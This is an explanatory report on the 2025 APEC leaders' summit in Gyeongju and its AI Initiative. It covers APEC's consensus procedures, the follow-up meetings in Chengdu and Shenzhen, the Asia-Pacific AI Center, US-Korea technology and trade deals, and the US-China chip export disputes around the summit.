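# The 2025 APEC summit in Gyeongju and its AI initiative

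## Gyeongju, APEC and the summit week

The leaders of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 members around the Pacific, met in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 31 October and 1 November 2025. They adopted a general statement (the Gyeongju Declaration), a framework on demographic change, and the APEC Artificial Intelligence Initiative (2026–2030), hereafter the AI Initiative.

Several other events took place around that meeting. The United States and South Korea signed a memorandum on technology, Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in the port city of Busan, Xi promoted a new world organisation for AI cooperation, and the American chip designer Nvidia announced large deliveries of AI chips to Korea. Only the leaders' texts came from APEC. The rest was business between particular governments or companies, and any commitments it involved have to be assessed case by case.

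### How APEC decides

APEC began in 1989 as an informal dialogue and has had a secretariat in Singapore since 1993. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* list the members: Australia, Brunei, Canada, Chile, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea, Peru, the Philippines, Russia, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, the United States and Vietnam. APEC calls them "economies", officially because they deal with one another on trade and economic matters, but the word also allows Hong Kong to be a member alongside China, and Taiwan to take part under the name Chinese Taipei. According to Hairsine (2025), in *APEC summit adopts declarations on AI and demographic change* for the German broadcaster DW, the members together account for 50% of world trade and 61% of world output.

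APEC has little formal structure for a group of its weight. It has no treaty, and members take on no legal duty by agreeing to a text. Decisions need consensus, so Brunei can hold up a sentence as effectively as the United States can. APEC's *How we work* puts members' annual contributions to the central budget at 5 million US dollars, which has to cover the secretariat and a range of projects. Anything expensive therefore depends on a member volunteering to pay.

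An APEC text usually passes through several levels. Officials and experts from the member economies meet in working groups, where they compare practice, run training projects and draft. Four committees coordinate the groups. The senior officials above them, one team per economy, meet about five times a year to oversee the whole programme and prepare recommendations. Ministers then meet by subject, such as finance, energy or education, and issue statements. The leaders meet once, near the end of the year, and their declaration sets the priorities for the officials' next round. In 2025 AI went through all the main stages. According to APEC (2025), the officials' meetings that ended in Gyeongju in March included policy dialogues on AI governance. The digital ministers took up the subject in August, and the leaders adopted their text on it in November.

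A text that needs consensus at every level tends to keep only what nobody objects to. On trade, for example, Hairsine reported that Xi called on the leaders on 31 October to protect the multilateral trading system. The next day's declaration (APEC, 2025) contains no such appeal and never mentions the World Trade Organization. In it, the leaders "note the various discussions on the current state and future of global trade".

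An APEC host mostly controls procedure. It nominates the chair of the main meetings, proposes the year's theme and priorities, picks the cities, and can call ministers together on a subject that has never had its own meeting, as South Korea did with digital policy and AI. It can also propose a draft text and offer money, but it cannot get a clause adopted if any member refuses it.

Korea ran into this limit with its plan to host an Asia-Pacific AI Center. *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* (Asia Business Daily, 2026) cites an APEC official as saying that some countries had opposed a clause on the centre, and that they agreed only after Oh Hyun-joo, a deputy director of Korea's National Security Office, worked through the night. The article places the clause in the leaders' joint declaration, but the Gyeongju Declaration does not mention a centre, and the Korean government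 attributes the plan to the AI Initiative.

When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, they restated APEC's "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building principles" in the opening paragraphs of their text (APEC, 2026).

### The host city

Gyeongju has roughly a quarter of a million inhabitants and lies about 280 km southeast of Seoul. It was the capital of the Silla kingdom from 57 BC to AD 935, and tombs, temples and palace sites still draw most of its visitors. Early in the contest to host the summit, when Busan, Incheon and the island of Jeju were also candidates, Asia Business Daily's *APEC Summit Bid in Gyeongju 'All In'* described Gyeongju as the only small or medium-sized city among them. Its backers pointed to earlier summits in small places such as Los Cabos in Mexico.

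Gyeongju and its province, North Gyeongsang, declared their bid to host the summit in July 2021 and then collected 1,463,874 signatures, according to Asia Business Daily's *APEC Transforms Gyeongju*. That is more than five times the city's population, so the campaign clearly reached well beyond the city.

Gyeongju, Incheon and Jeju were the finalists to host the summit. A selection committee inspected the three cities in May 2024 and voted on 20 June. The South Korean foreign ministry's *4th Meeting of Host City Selection Committee for 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation* (2024) lists four criteria: the quality of the bid's purpose and plan, the city's conditions and infrastructure for international conferences, practical conditions for running the meeting, and the expected contribution to national policy and regional development. Gyeongju won by a majority. The stated reasons were its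 potential to serve national and regional policy goals and its tourism and cultural resources, and did not include its conference facilities.

Incheon's mayor, Yoo Jeong-bok, objected to the decision on these grounds, comparing it to "disqualifying a perfect scorer on the college entrance exam" (Asia Business Daily, *Yoo Jeong-bok "Cannot Accept APEC Host City Selection Result"*). The organising committee confirmed Gyeongju anyway on 27 June and gave the losing cities a share of the year's other meetings (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *2nd Meeting of Korea APEC 2025 Organizing Committee*, 2024). Incheon later hosted the AI ministers.

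There is little documentation of any AI project that Gyeongju gained from the summit. Asia Business Daily's *The Year of "Golden Gyeongju" Recognized by the World* describes the city's ten "post-APEC" projects, which include a forum, a cultural centre, a renovated resort district and gardens for the 21 economies. It mentions AI data centres only as something that a new hydrogen fuel cell plant might one day attract. Edaily's *경주 APEC 기념관 개관* (2026) reports that the city opened a memorial hall in its old Expo park a year after the summit, and that the province said it would narrow its post-APEC plans to the more feasible ones with the widest effects.

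Gyeongju's larger goal is to host the Asia-Pacific AI Center, but it has competition from Pohang, a steel city in the same province with a strong science university. Pohang declared its bid on 22 December 2025 at a ceremony where Google Cloud spoke in support, as Asia Business Daily's *From Korea’s Leading Industrial City to the Hub of Asia-Pacific AI Cooperation* reported. Gyeongju's mayor proposed a compromise in a July newspaper column, *APEC의 성공, 이제는 아태 AI센터로 이어져야 한다* (Joo, 2026), in which Pohang would take research and technical trials while Gyeongju would take training, policy exchange and international cooperation. He also noted that the government was basing the project on its foreign aid budget, which makes sense given how little money APEC has of its own. The site had evidently still not been decided that summer. In November, President Lee Jae Myung told the Shenzhen summit that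 the centre was "now being established", according to *Lee outlines Korea's role in APEC cooperation on AI, energy, inclusive growth* (2026).

North Gyeongsang has done better in AI than Gyeongju, though largely through ordinary national programmes. In 2026 the industry ministry picked three industrial complexes for trials of AI in manufacturing, and two of them are in the province, at Gumi and Pohang. These two have 48.1 billion won to spend (Lee Chang-jae, 2026, *경북도, 전국 3곳 중 2곳 싹쓸이*). Pohang is also to get a commercial data centre built for AI. In June, Metro's *경북도, '포항 AI전용 데이터센터' 내년 10월 국내 최초 상업운전 개시* (2026) reported that the centre would start operating in October 2027. By August, the project had cleared the review for a regional investment fund, and the start had moved to 2028 (Nam, 2026, *국내 최초 상업용 AI 데이터센터 포항서 '첫 삽'*).

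### What South Korea wanted from its year

The year's theme, "Building a Sustainable Tomorrow", and its priorities, "Connect, Innovate, Prosper", were set before Lee took office in June 2025. He shifted their focus strongly towards AI. In a speech to business leaders in Gyeongju on 29 October, he called AI the core driver of sustainable development today and presented the AI Initiative as Korea's proposal (Financial News, *Lee Proposes 'AI Initiative'*, 2025).

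Part of the aim was domestic standing. Lee's government wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, which in practice means third place behind the United States and China. This goal appears throughout Korean policy. *인공지능정책센터 출범* (Kang, 2026), for instance, cites it among the reasons for a new AI policy centre that opened in Seoul in June 2026. A country can claim third place more easily if other governments treat it as a convenor, so Korea also wanted an institution, the Asia-Pacific AI Center, which was to be the first international AI body in the country.

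At the leaders' second session on 1 November, Lee promised a global version of his "AI basic society", in which everybody shares in the benefits of AI, according to Financial News' *President Lee* (2025).

The South Korean government's briefing on the state portal smartcity.go.kr (2025) described the AI Initiative as APEC's first shared vision for AI and the first summit-level agreement on AI to include both the United States and China. The first claim is fair, but the second is somewhat overstated because G20 leaders, including Trump and Xi, had already welcomed a set of non-binding AI principles at Osaka in 2019.

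Korean officials also credit Gyeongju with a larger success. According to Asia Business Daily, the agreement on the centre prompted the presidential office to pursue the AI work of other international bodies too. Seven countries competed for a "Global AI Hub" linked to the United Nations, and in May 2026 Korea issued a joint statement on it with nine international organisations and five development banks. This account comes mostly from people in the government and ruling party who worked on the bid, so hindsight may make the link between Gyeongju and the hub look more direct than it was. Park (2026) reported in *글로벌 이어 '아태 AI 허브'까지* that the government planned to start budgeting in the second half of 2026 for a special AI zone, part of an "Asia-Pacific AI hub" that it had conceived around the summit.

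### The calendar

| Date in 2025 | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Incheon | APEC's digital and AI ministers meet for the first time and adopt the Incheon statement |
| 29 October | Gyeongju | Trump makes a state visit; the United States and South Korea sign the Technology Prosperity Deal; Lee addresses the APEC CEO Summit |
| 30 October | Busan | Trump and Xi meet, after which Trump flies home |
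| 31 October | Gyeongju | The leaders' meeting opens; Nvidia announces its plans for Korea |
| 1 November | Gyeongju | The leaders adopt the Gyeongju Declaration and the AI Initiative; Xi names Shenzhen as the next venue |

Trump was in Korea for the two days before the leaders' meeting but left before it began. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent represented the United States in the leaders' sessions, while Xi stayed for the meeting. Trump's absence made no formal difference, because a delegation's consent counts the same whoever gives it. The United States had also taken part in the process at a lower level. The director of the White House science office had come to Incheon in August, a visit noted in the headline of Asia Business Daily's *Senior Officials Including US White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*. But Trump's absence did leave Xi more senior than Bessent, his American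 counterpart at the meeting. Trump attended the following year's summit in Shenzhen.

### Chips, data centres and export controls

Much of what governments and companies announced that week concerned hardware. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, where the computer can work out each dot on the screen separately. Today's AI needs the same kind of work, because a large model consists of billions of numbers that the computer multiplies and adds repeatedly. To train a model, developers feed it large amounts of text or images and adjust the numbers slightly at each step, using thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Answering users' questions also takes GPUs, and for a popular service it can take more of them than training did.

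An AI data centre houses these chips, the fast links that let them work as one machine, the cooling and the power supply. Power matters most, so the industry measures a data centre's size in megawatts. The Pohang project is planned to have 40 megawatts, enough for about 20,000 GPUs if each chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. A data centre also needs a site, permits and a grid connection, which often take longer to get than the chips.

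In September 2026 the Korean cabinet approved a budget proposal for 2027 that gives the science ministry 9.4 trillion won for AI, 84.3% more than the year before. Seo (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*, reports that 3.85 trillion won of this is for 10,000 GPUs in the class of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. That comes to 385 million won per GPU, which suggests that the money also covers the equipment around the chips. The government also plans to build a National AI Computing Center to widen access to machines for training AI models, according to W.Media's *South Korea’s Ministry of Science and ICT plans to launch a National* (2026).

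Governments compete over this hardware because few firms can supply it. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them, and two Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, make much of the specialised memory they need. A country without enough chips can rent computing power from foreign companies, but then its hospitals, ministries and armed forces rely on machines that another government may be able to cut off. Governments that want to avoid this seek sovereign AI, meaning models and computing capacity that a country controls and runs at home.

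A government can use export controls to cut off another country's supply of chips. The United States requires a licence to sell advanced AI chips to certain countries, or bans the sale outright, and its rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology. The US government says its concern is military use, though the controls also slow a competitor. At the time of the summit, they kept Blackwell, Nvidia's leading generation of chips, out of China. South Korea, an American ally, could buy Blackwell chips in large quantities, as long as Nvidia had them to sell and the US government continued to allow it.

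## What APEC's members agreed on AI

The AI Initiative is a short document listing voluntary actions that APEC's members can take on AI between 2026 and 2030. The fourth of its six numbered paragraphs takes up most of the text and sets out twelve actions under three goals.

### From Incheon to Gyeongju

Korea was already leading work on the text when APEC's digital and AI ministers met in Incheon on 4 August 2025. In a release on the meeting, APEC (2025) stressed the growing need for "trusted, reliable and human-centered approaches" to digital technology and AI.

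The ministers' joint text, the Incheon statement, deals mostly with digital technology in general (APEC, 2025). It usually mentions AI as an example of such technology, as in "ICT and digital technologies such as AI", where ICT stands for information and communications technology. The ministers wanted more people to have good internet connections and the skills to use them, and users to be able to trust what they found online. Near the end they commended the work on "an APEC AI initiative, under the leadership of Korea", due by the end of the year.

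There is no sign of an open dispute over AI in Incheon. The chair's separate statement (APEC, 2025) records only that some delegations raised the situations in Ukraine and Gaza, and that others thought APEC was the wrong place to discuss them.

The AI Initiative clearly draws on the Incheon statement. It repeats, almost unchanged, two sentences on the communications networks that AI depends on and on meeting the demand for data without wasting energy, as well as a phrase about "human-centered" policies for workers and education.

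### The three goals

The first goal is AI transformation, meaning the spread of AI through an economy. The most concrete action under it is the voluntary readiness and impact review, in which a member examines how far it has developed and adopted AI and picks its priorities. For example, Papua New Guinea could find that its ministries lack trained staff and ask other members for help with courses. APEC (2025) contains no common method for these reviews, and members do not have to publish their results. The other actions under this goal are exchanges of policy and good practice, cross-border partnerships between governments and companies (especially for small firms), joint research, and continued work on secure and reliable use.

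The second goal is capacity "at all levels", which mostly means training:

- Governments are to develop AI tools for public services and teach their staff to use them.
- Businesses, including start-ups, should get advice suited to their sector.
- Workers should have access to retraining and to help in finding jobs as AI changes the labour market.
- The general public should learn basic digital skills and how to use AI responsibly.

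The fifth action under this goal is regional cooperation, which includes the Asia-Pacific AI Center. The leaders "acknowledge Korea's decision as host economy" to establish the centre for training, innovation and information sharing. Korea alone will fund and operate it, and APEC will have no say in how Korea runs it. The leaders also acknowledge "similar initiatives and efforts of other economies", so any other member can open a centre of its own.

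The third goal is investment in infrastructure, which here covers cloud computing, data centres, power plants and electricity grids. Governments are to "take appropriate measures" to upgrade digital infrastructure, one of the AI Initiative's strongest requests. The leaders encourage companies to invest and to use AI in power systems, for example to predict demand. They also want governments and investors to discuss joint financing. They name no sums and do not mention chips or export controls, although members need chips to make use of data centres.

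### How the follow-up works

The leaders encourage all of APEC's working groups to build the AI Initiative into their own plans "where appropriate". The groups report what they have done to the Digital Economy Steering Group (DESG), which looks after APEC's general roadmap for the internet and digital economy, and the Telecommunications and Information Working Group (TELWG). DESG and TELWG review progress at a joint meeting every year. DESG includes the result in its annual report to the senior officials' last meeting of the year. A final review follows in 2030.

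A weakness of this arrangement is that the reviewers have nothing definite to measure. The AI Initiative has no targets, no common budget and no penalty for doing nothing. Eight sentences in its list of actions begin with "Encourage". Members are also to share information on "related activities", so a government can report a training scheme it would have run anyway. Officials who read five years of such reports could still learn something, mainly about what other governments are trying.

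### Safety, risk and fairness

The ministers in Incheon wanted members to use technology responsibly and to "mitigate risks", including risks to safety. They called for risk management strategies to protect businesses, individuals and workers, and supported further work on "trust, safety, fairness and confidence" in technologies such as AI.

The AI Initiative does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "fairness". It refers once to "addressing challenges" and once to the "responsible use of AI", in the passage on educating consumers. The Incheon ministers had named "safety, security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability" as key to the benefits of digitalisation. The leaders' lists in the AI Initiative and the Gyeongju Declaration omit "safety" and keep the other four in the same order.

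The omission seems unlikely to be an oversight, given how closely the drafters followed the earlier wording. Korean press accounts of the negotiations concentrate on trade and do not explain it. The references to security, trustworthiness and reliability still cover part of what people mean by safe AI, but the leaders no longer state that AI might cause harm and that governments should prepare for it.

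### The Gyeongju Declaration and the dispute over trade

AI comes up in seven of the Gyeongju Declaration's 25 paragraphs. Only paragraph 15 deals mainly with it.

| Paragraph | Subject | What the leaders agreed about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The state of the region | AI and demographic change will have deep, long-term effects |
| 7 | Trade procedures | AI could make them easier, and members should share experience voluntarily |
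| 12 | Culture and creative industries | Digital technologies, including AI, support creativity |
| 14 | Digital policy | People, workers and firms need to be able to trust the "digital and AI ecosystem" |
| 15 | AI | The leaders endorse the AI Initiative and repeat its three goals |
| 19 | Energy | AI has "innovative potential" |
| 22 | Health | AI could improve diagnosis and treatment, and more people should benefit from it |

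Neither the Declaration nor the AI Initiative mentions WAICO, the world AI organisation that Xi was promoting that week.

Trade was the hardest part of the Declaration. The Trump administration opposed references to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and some feared before the summit that the leaders might not agree on a declaration at all. According to Asia Business Daily, the talks went on until 7:30 in the morning. The negotiators settled the dispute by leaving the WTO out of the leaders' Declaration and addressing it in a separate joint statement by the foreign and trade ministers, who recognised its importance and called for its comprehensive reform. In paragraph 24 of the Declaration, the leaders commended the outcomes of the ministers' meeting, which gave some backing to the WTO wording without repeating it.

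Lee announced the result about six hours after negotiators finished, according to Financial News' *‘Gyeongju Declaration’ Omits Multilateral Free Trade Language* (2025). He told foreign journalists that the main disputes had been over trade and investment. The newspaper also said the Trump–Xi meeting on 30 October had helped prevent a clash over the text.

### Whether a voluntary text is worth having

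Lee's office stressed that both the United States and China had accepted the AI Initiative. APEC decides by consensus, so any text the leaders adopted would have had both countries' support, and their acceptance alone proves little. But the leaders could have failed to agree on any text, as the trade dispute showed. The best argument for the AI Initiative is that the two governments approved a shared five-year programme even though they compete over AI and Washington resists international rules for it.

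The programme could also help officials who want to arrange a course or compare policies with another government, because they can cite a text that both countries' leaders adopted. Eduardo Pedrosa, who heads APEC's secretariat, called it "a practical framework to share expertise", according to APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026). Outside observers have made a similar case for the statement that APEC's digital ministers adopted in 2026. CADE's *APEC adopts regional AI agenda focused on connectivity, skills, and trusted AI* describes the commitments as voluntary but also as a common reference point for the region. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *APEC Advances Digital Cooperation Through a New Ministerial Statement* says the text is not binding but may influence later policies.

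The case against the AI Initiative is that every government can honour the full text without changing its existing policy, because the leaders acknowledge "member economies' different approaches to their respective AI policies". Washington and Beijing conceded nothing by accepting it, and it omits the subjects on which they disagree, such as access to advanced chips. On this view, the Initiative records only that 21 governments support training and investment, which was already clear.

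Both sides can cite the wording to support their view, so it is better to judge the initiative by what members did in 2026 that they probably would not have done without it.

### The Asia-Pacific AI Center a year on

The centre should be the easiest promise to keep, since Korea needs no other member's money or permission. It was still unfinished when Lee spoke to the other leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Choi (2026), in *李대통령 “추진 중인 아태 AI센터…인공지능 협력·혁신 구심점될 것”*, quoted him as calling it *추진 중인*, or "being pursued", which is vaguer than "now being established" in the English version. Yi (2026), in *Lee urges APEC leaders to back renewed talks with North Korea*, reported Lee as saying that the centre would draw on the member economies' expertise. *Lee outlines Korea's role in APEC cooperation on AI, energy, inclusive growth* reports that he was more specific about what Korea could teach,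 saying it would share lessons from developing advanced models with private companies, expanding computing capacity and using AI in factories.

Korea has moved faster on a domestic project with a similar name, the Asia-Pacific AI Hub, which is to consist of special districts where companies can try out AI. Park reported a budget of 10.5 billion won for 2026 and further support until 2030. Officials were considering exemptions from regulation, priority access to government GPUs and visa-free entry for foreign specialists.

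The science ministry and its IT promotion agency opened applications on 7 September. They admitted seven regions, and each can expect an average of 2.3 billion won over two years (Lee Na-yeon, 2026, *정부, 아태 AI 특화지구 7곳 확정…지역 거점 '글로벌 실증허브'로*). North Gyeongsang, the province that includes Gyeongju, is not on the list, although its city of Pohang had declared its interest. Projects start with a year of trials, for instance of on-demand self-driving buses or of systems that let factories on one industrial estate share production data. In the second year, the money can go towards finding foreign customers and meeting foreign rules, including the European Union's AI Act.

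This scheme should not count as delivering the centre, because its main purpose is to help Korean AI companies sell abroad and to attract foreign firms to Korean regions. The AI Initiative describes a centre that would help other economies build their own abilities. Some of the trials may well benefit both, but it is unclear how the government plans to connect the two projects.

China has used the same opportunity as Korea. APEC's ministers for small and medium-sized enterprises met in Guangzhou on 4 September 2026, and the next day China Radio International's *아시아·태평양 AI 중소기업 발전 지원 협력센터, 중국 광저우에 설립* (2026) reported that an Asia-Pacific centre to help such businesses with AI had been set up there. The leaders had allowed for this when they acknowledged the "similar initiatives" of other members.

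### Chengdu, July 2026

China took over as APEC's host in 2026 and continued the new meeting of digital and AI ministers, holding it in Chengdu on 23 July. A high-level forum on AI followed the next day. The APEC secretariat's *Ministers Seek Common Ground on AI's Future in the Asia-Pacific* (2026) presented the ministers' meeting as "taking forward" the AI Initiative. In their statement (APEC, 2026), the ministers named the AI Initiative among the documents that guide their work. They agreed to meet again in Vietnam in 2027.

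APEC ministers discussed risk again in Chengdu, but more narrowly than in Incheon. They acknowledged "data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of AI", expressed deep concern about scams in particular, and wanted a "safe, secure, reliable, trusted and resilient digital environment". The dangers they named come mainly from people who abuse technology. The Incheon ministers had also written of risks related to safety and reliability, which could include AI systems that fail without anyone misusing them.

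The ministers also went further than the AI Initiative on open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. They encouraged members to support open-source models and projects with strong security checks, while respecting intellectual property. The forum's participants repeated this the next day in APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026). They also encouraged governments to consider "policies that address risks", and promised to hold policy dialogues on AI at DESG's plenary meetings. This adds modestly to the follow-up by giving officials a regular occasion to discuss AI itself as well as each other's progress reports.

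APEC reported that participants in the forum's discussion asked for more transparency from AI developers and for systems of governance that work across borders. These were among the more demanding ideas raised, and the forum's statement included neither.

Chengdu counts in the AI Initiative's favour. Two bodies used the Initiative as a starting point within nine months, and the United States accepted new wording on AI at a meeting that China chaired. But neither Chengdu text lists a readiness review, policy change or investment that a member undertook because of the Initiative. The ministers commended the "significant achievements" of DESG and TELWG without describing them.

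### Shenzhen, November 2026

China wanted the leaders to go further in Shenzhen. Two days before they adopted their texts, EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026) reported that China was seeking a statement that combined wider use of AI with safeguards. The same day, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired APEC's senior officials, said members were focused on safe deployment and responsible use and had reached "an important consensus", according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

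By contrast, the statement that the leaders adopted on 19 November is mainly about jobs, and its title does not mention AI. In the text (APEC, 2026), "AI" occurs only in the name of the AI Initiative. Elsewhere the leaders write "digital and emerging technologies" instead, using the phrase more than a dozen times.

In places the wording seems to have been swapped mechanically. The AI Initiative had asked governments to consider people's differing levels of "digital and AI literacy and foundational AI knowledge". In the Shenzhen statement, "foundational AI knowledge" became "foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge". The press reports from before the summit do not explain the change, and it is unclear whether the proposal EconoTimes described was an earlier draft of this statement.

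The leaders' general text, the Shenzhen Outlook, follows the same pattern in its passages on innovation. It adopts the Chengdu ministers' list of risks but replaces "AI and other emerging technologies" with "digital and emerging technologies". It does restore the idea of risk, which the leaders in Gyeongju had left out of their AI texts. It also commends APEC's efforts "to advance discussions" on such technologies, "including the APEC AI Initiative". This praise is modest but probably accurate, as the initiative was only a year old.

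The new statement on jobs overlaps with the AI Initiative's goal of training workers, but the leaders assigned its follow-up to APEC's Human Resource Development Working Group, which will report through a separate annual paper on economic and technical cooperation. DESG and TELWG will still review the AI Initiative. An economy that retrains its workers to use AI may therefore be able to report this through both channels without having a target to meet.

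## What the United States and China pursued around the summit

The United States came to Korea seeking Korean investment and closer technical cooperation with an ally, while China sought support for a new world organisation on AI. Both hoped to calm their trade war. They pursued almost all of these aims outside APEC, and some involved sums far beyond APEC's budget of a few million dollars.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

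Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 29 October 2025. The deal is a memorandum of understanding, which records what the two governments intend to do. The United States had signed similar memorandums with Britain in September and with Japan earlier that week. *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that the Japanese and Korean deals are not legally binding and commit no money.

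The deal also covers biotechnology, quantum technology, space and mobile networks. According to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea*, four of its parts bear on AI:

- **Exports:** The two countries will coordinate their sales of AI abroad. American and Korean companies could, for example, jointly offer a third country a data centre with Nvidia chips and Korean memory.
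- **Technology protection:** Both governments will strengthen their rules, and the enforcement of them, against sensitive technology reaching rivals.
- **Data hosting:** Washington will work with Seoul to reduce burdens on technology companies, especially barriers to new ways of storing data.
- **AI institutes:** The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Korea AI Safety Institute will refocus their partnership on metrology and standards.

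Metrology is the science of measurement. In AI, it could mean agreeing on how to test a model so that laboratories in both countries get the same result. This can help with safety, because a government needs a reliable test before it can set a limit. But the American institute dropped "Safety" from its name earlier in 2025, and the new focus continues that shift away from safety.

Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department official, told McKenzie that the memoranda could lead to significant collaboration if they received enough support. He also warned that new projects might have to pass a full review on each side, so results could take years. The State Department had closed its Office of Science and Technology Cooperation, which oversaw such agreements, earlier in 2025.

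The main follow-up so far is a working group, which the United States and South Korea agreed to launch in February 2026. The State Department and the Korean science ministry lead it. MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026) reported that the group's results were due at a meeting of the countries' joint science committee later that year. The group does not appear to have published any by early December.

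### The US–Korea trade and investment deal

The United States and South Korea announced a trade deal in July 2025, and Trump and Lee reaffirmed it in Gyeongju. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* sets out the terms. The United States applies a 15% tariff to most Korean goods, including cars. South Korea invests $350 billion in the United States, with $150 billion for shipbuilding and $200 billion for other sectors, such as energy, semiconductors and AI.

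South Korea does not have to provide more than 20 billion dollars of the second sum in any calendar year, so it can spread the payments over at least ten years. The limit exists because buying so many dollars at once could weaken the Korean won. If the won comes under pressure anyway, Seoul can ask to change the amount or timing, but Washington has promised only to consider the request in good faith.

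In the semiconductor clause, the United States "intends" to give Korean chips terms no worse than those in any future agreement with a partner that trades at least as many chips as Korea does. The clause sets no tariff itself. Taiwan is the obvious candidate for such an agreement, so the clause should stop Taiwanese chipmakers from gaining a tariff advantage over Samsung and SK hynix, but Washington decides which partners are large enough to count.

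The terms on digital services are firmer. Both governments "commit" to ensure that Korean rules on online platforms and fees for using Korean networks do not discriminate against American companies. They also agreed to make it easier to move data, including location data, across borders. An American AI or cloud company could therefore gain more from the trade deal than from the Technology Prosperity Deal, which has only a general promise on data hosting.

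The 15% ceiling on tariffs still held in October 2026, but its legal basis had changed. After the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's original "reciprocal" tariffs in February 2026, his administration used Section 301, a part of American trade law that covers unfair foreign practices, to impose a 12.5% tariff on South Korea over imports made with forced labour. In July, South Korea's government said Washington had promised to respect the existing agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Korea says US to honor 15% tariff cap* (2026).

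That promise was soon in doubt. *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (Ko, 2026) reported in October that the United States was also investigating excess industrial capacity in 16 economies, including Korea. Officials in Seoul feared that a second tariff would take the total above 15%. Trump had also threatened to double tariffs if Korea did not join a $54 billion project to pipe and ship natural gas from Alaska.

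The investment has begun slowly. In early September, the first project was stuck in disputes over cost increases and ownership, Nam Hyun-woo (2026) reported in *Korea's 1st US investment project stalled over unclear terms*. By early October, South Korea had paid in 2.4 billion dollars, just over 1% of the 200 billion. The money is for a gas-fired power plant in Encinal, Texas, which is to supply AI data centres. Its planned capacity of about 6 gigawatts could power 150 data centres the size of the one planned for Pohang.

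The two governments disagree about what Korea has promised beyond that. On 30 September, the White House presented a 200-billion-dollar package that included the Alaska project, eight nuclear reactors and the Texas plant, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to unveil $200 billion investment in US projects by S. Korea* (2026). South Korea's industry minister protested to his American counterpart that this went further than they had agreed. Seoul maintains that it can still decide whether to invest, after checking that each project makes commercial sense, according to Lee Gyu-lee's *Korea protests US' unilateral announcement on Alaska LNG project* (2026).

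Plans for the reactors have since advanced further than those for the pipeline. In November, South Korea's ambassador in Washington wrote that the governments had agreed on a framework to put up to $120 billion into the eight reactors, while Korea's part in the Alaska project remained conditional (The Korea Times' *S. Korean envoy reaffirms Seoul's conditional approach to proposed Alaska LNG project*, 2026). Together, the reactors and the pipeline could take up to $174 billion of the $200 billion, leaving little for semiconductors or AI itself. The deal would then contribute to AI mainly by supplying electricity.

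### Trump and Xi in Busan

Trump and Xi met for 100 minutes in Busan on 30 October 2025, their first in-person meeting since 2019. They agreed to a one-year truce that mostly undid measures from the previous two months, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* (2025).

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl, a deadly opioid | Halves a 20% tariff that it had imposed over the drug | Does more to stop the trade |
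| Export restrictions | Delays its "50% rule" | Suspends its new licensing rules for rare earths for a year |
| Trade | Suspends investigations into semiconductors, logistics and shipbuilding | Buys American farm goods, oil and gas |
| Shipping | Suspends new port fees for a year | Does the same |

Export restrictions mattered most for technology, and each government put off one that could have hurt the other's industry. China delayed restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals whose supply it dominates and which manufacturers need for products from smartphones to fighter jets. The United States delayed its 50% rule, which would have extended existing restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on a US blacklist. The American ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China stayed in place.

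Trump had raised expectations that this ban would loosen by saying before the meeting that he would discuss Nvidia's "super duper" Blackwell chips with Xi. The German Marshall Fund identified the model as the B30A, a Blackwell chip more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia could then sell in China. After the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed Nvidia's access to China in general but not Blackwell. DW's *Trump-Xi talks buy time not trust over trade dispute* (2025) said that the leaders had also largely avoided discussing AI.

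Trump did not explain why he had left Blackwell out, but reporting from that week points to opposition at home. His remarks had drawn criticism from White House officials and members of Congress. Hawkins and Xiao (2025) wrote in *Nvidia chief still hopes to sell Blackwell chips to China* that many US officials feared he would give away the country's strongest technological asset for a trade deal. Hours after the meeting, House members introduced a bipartisan bill that would require chipmakers to serve American customers before Chinese ones.

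Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that week that the company had not applied for permission to sell Blackwell chips in China, though he hoped to do so "someday". The lack of an application may have made it easier for Trump to drop the subject, but domestic opposition seems the better explanation, since he had still been planning to raise it a day earlier.

### The brief return of Nvidia's chips to China

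Weeks later, in December 2025, Trump approved exports to China of a different chip, Nvidia's H200. It was the strongest chip of the Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) explains that the chips were to pass through the United States first so that the government could collect a 25% tariff on them.

Few H200s reached China at first, partly because Beijing did not let its companies buy freely. In July 2026, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). At the time, China was preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training AI models but still aimed to become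 self-sufficient.

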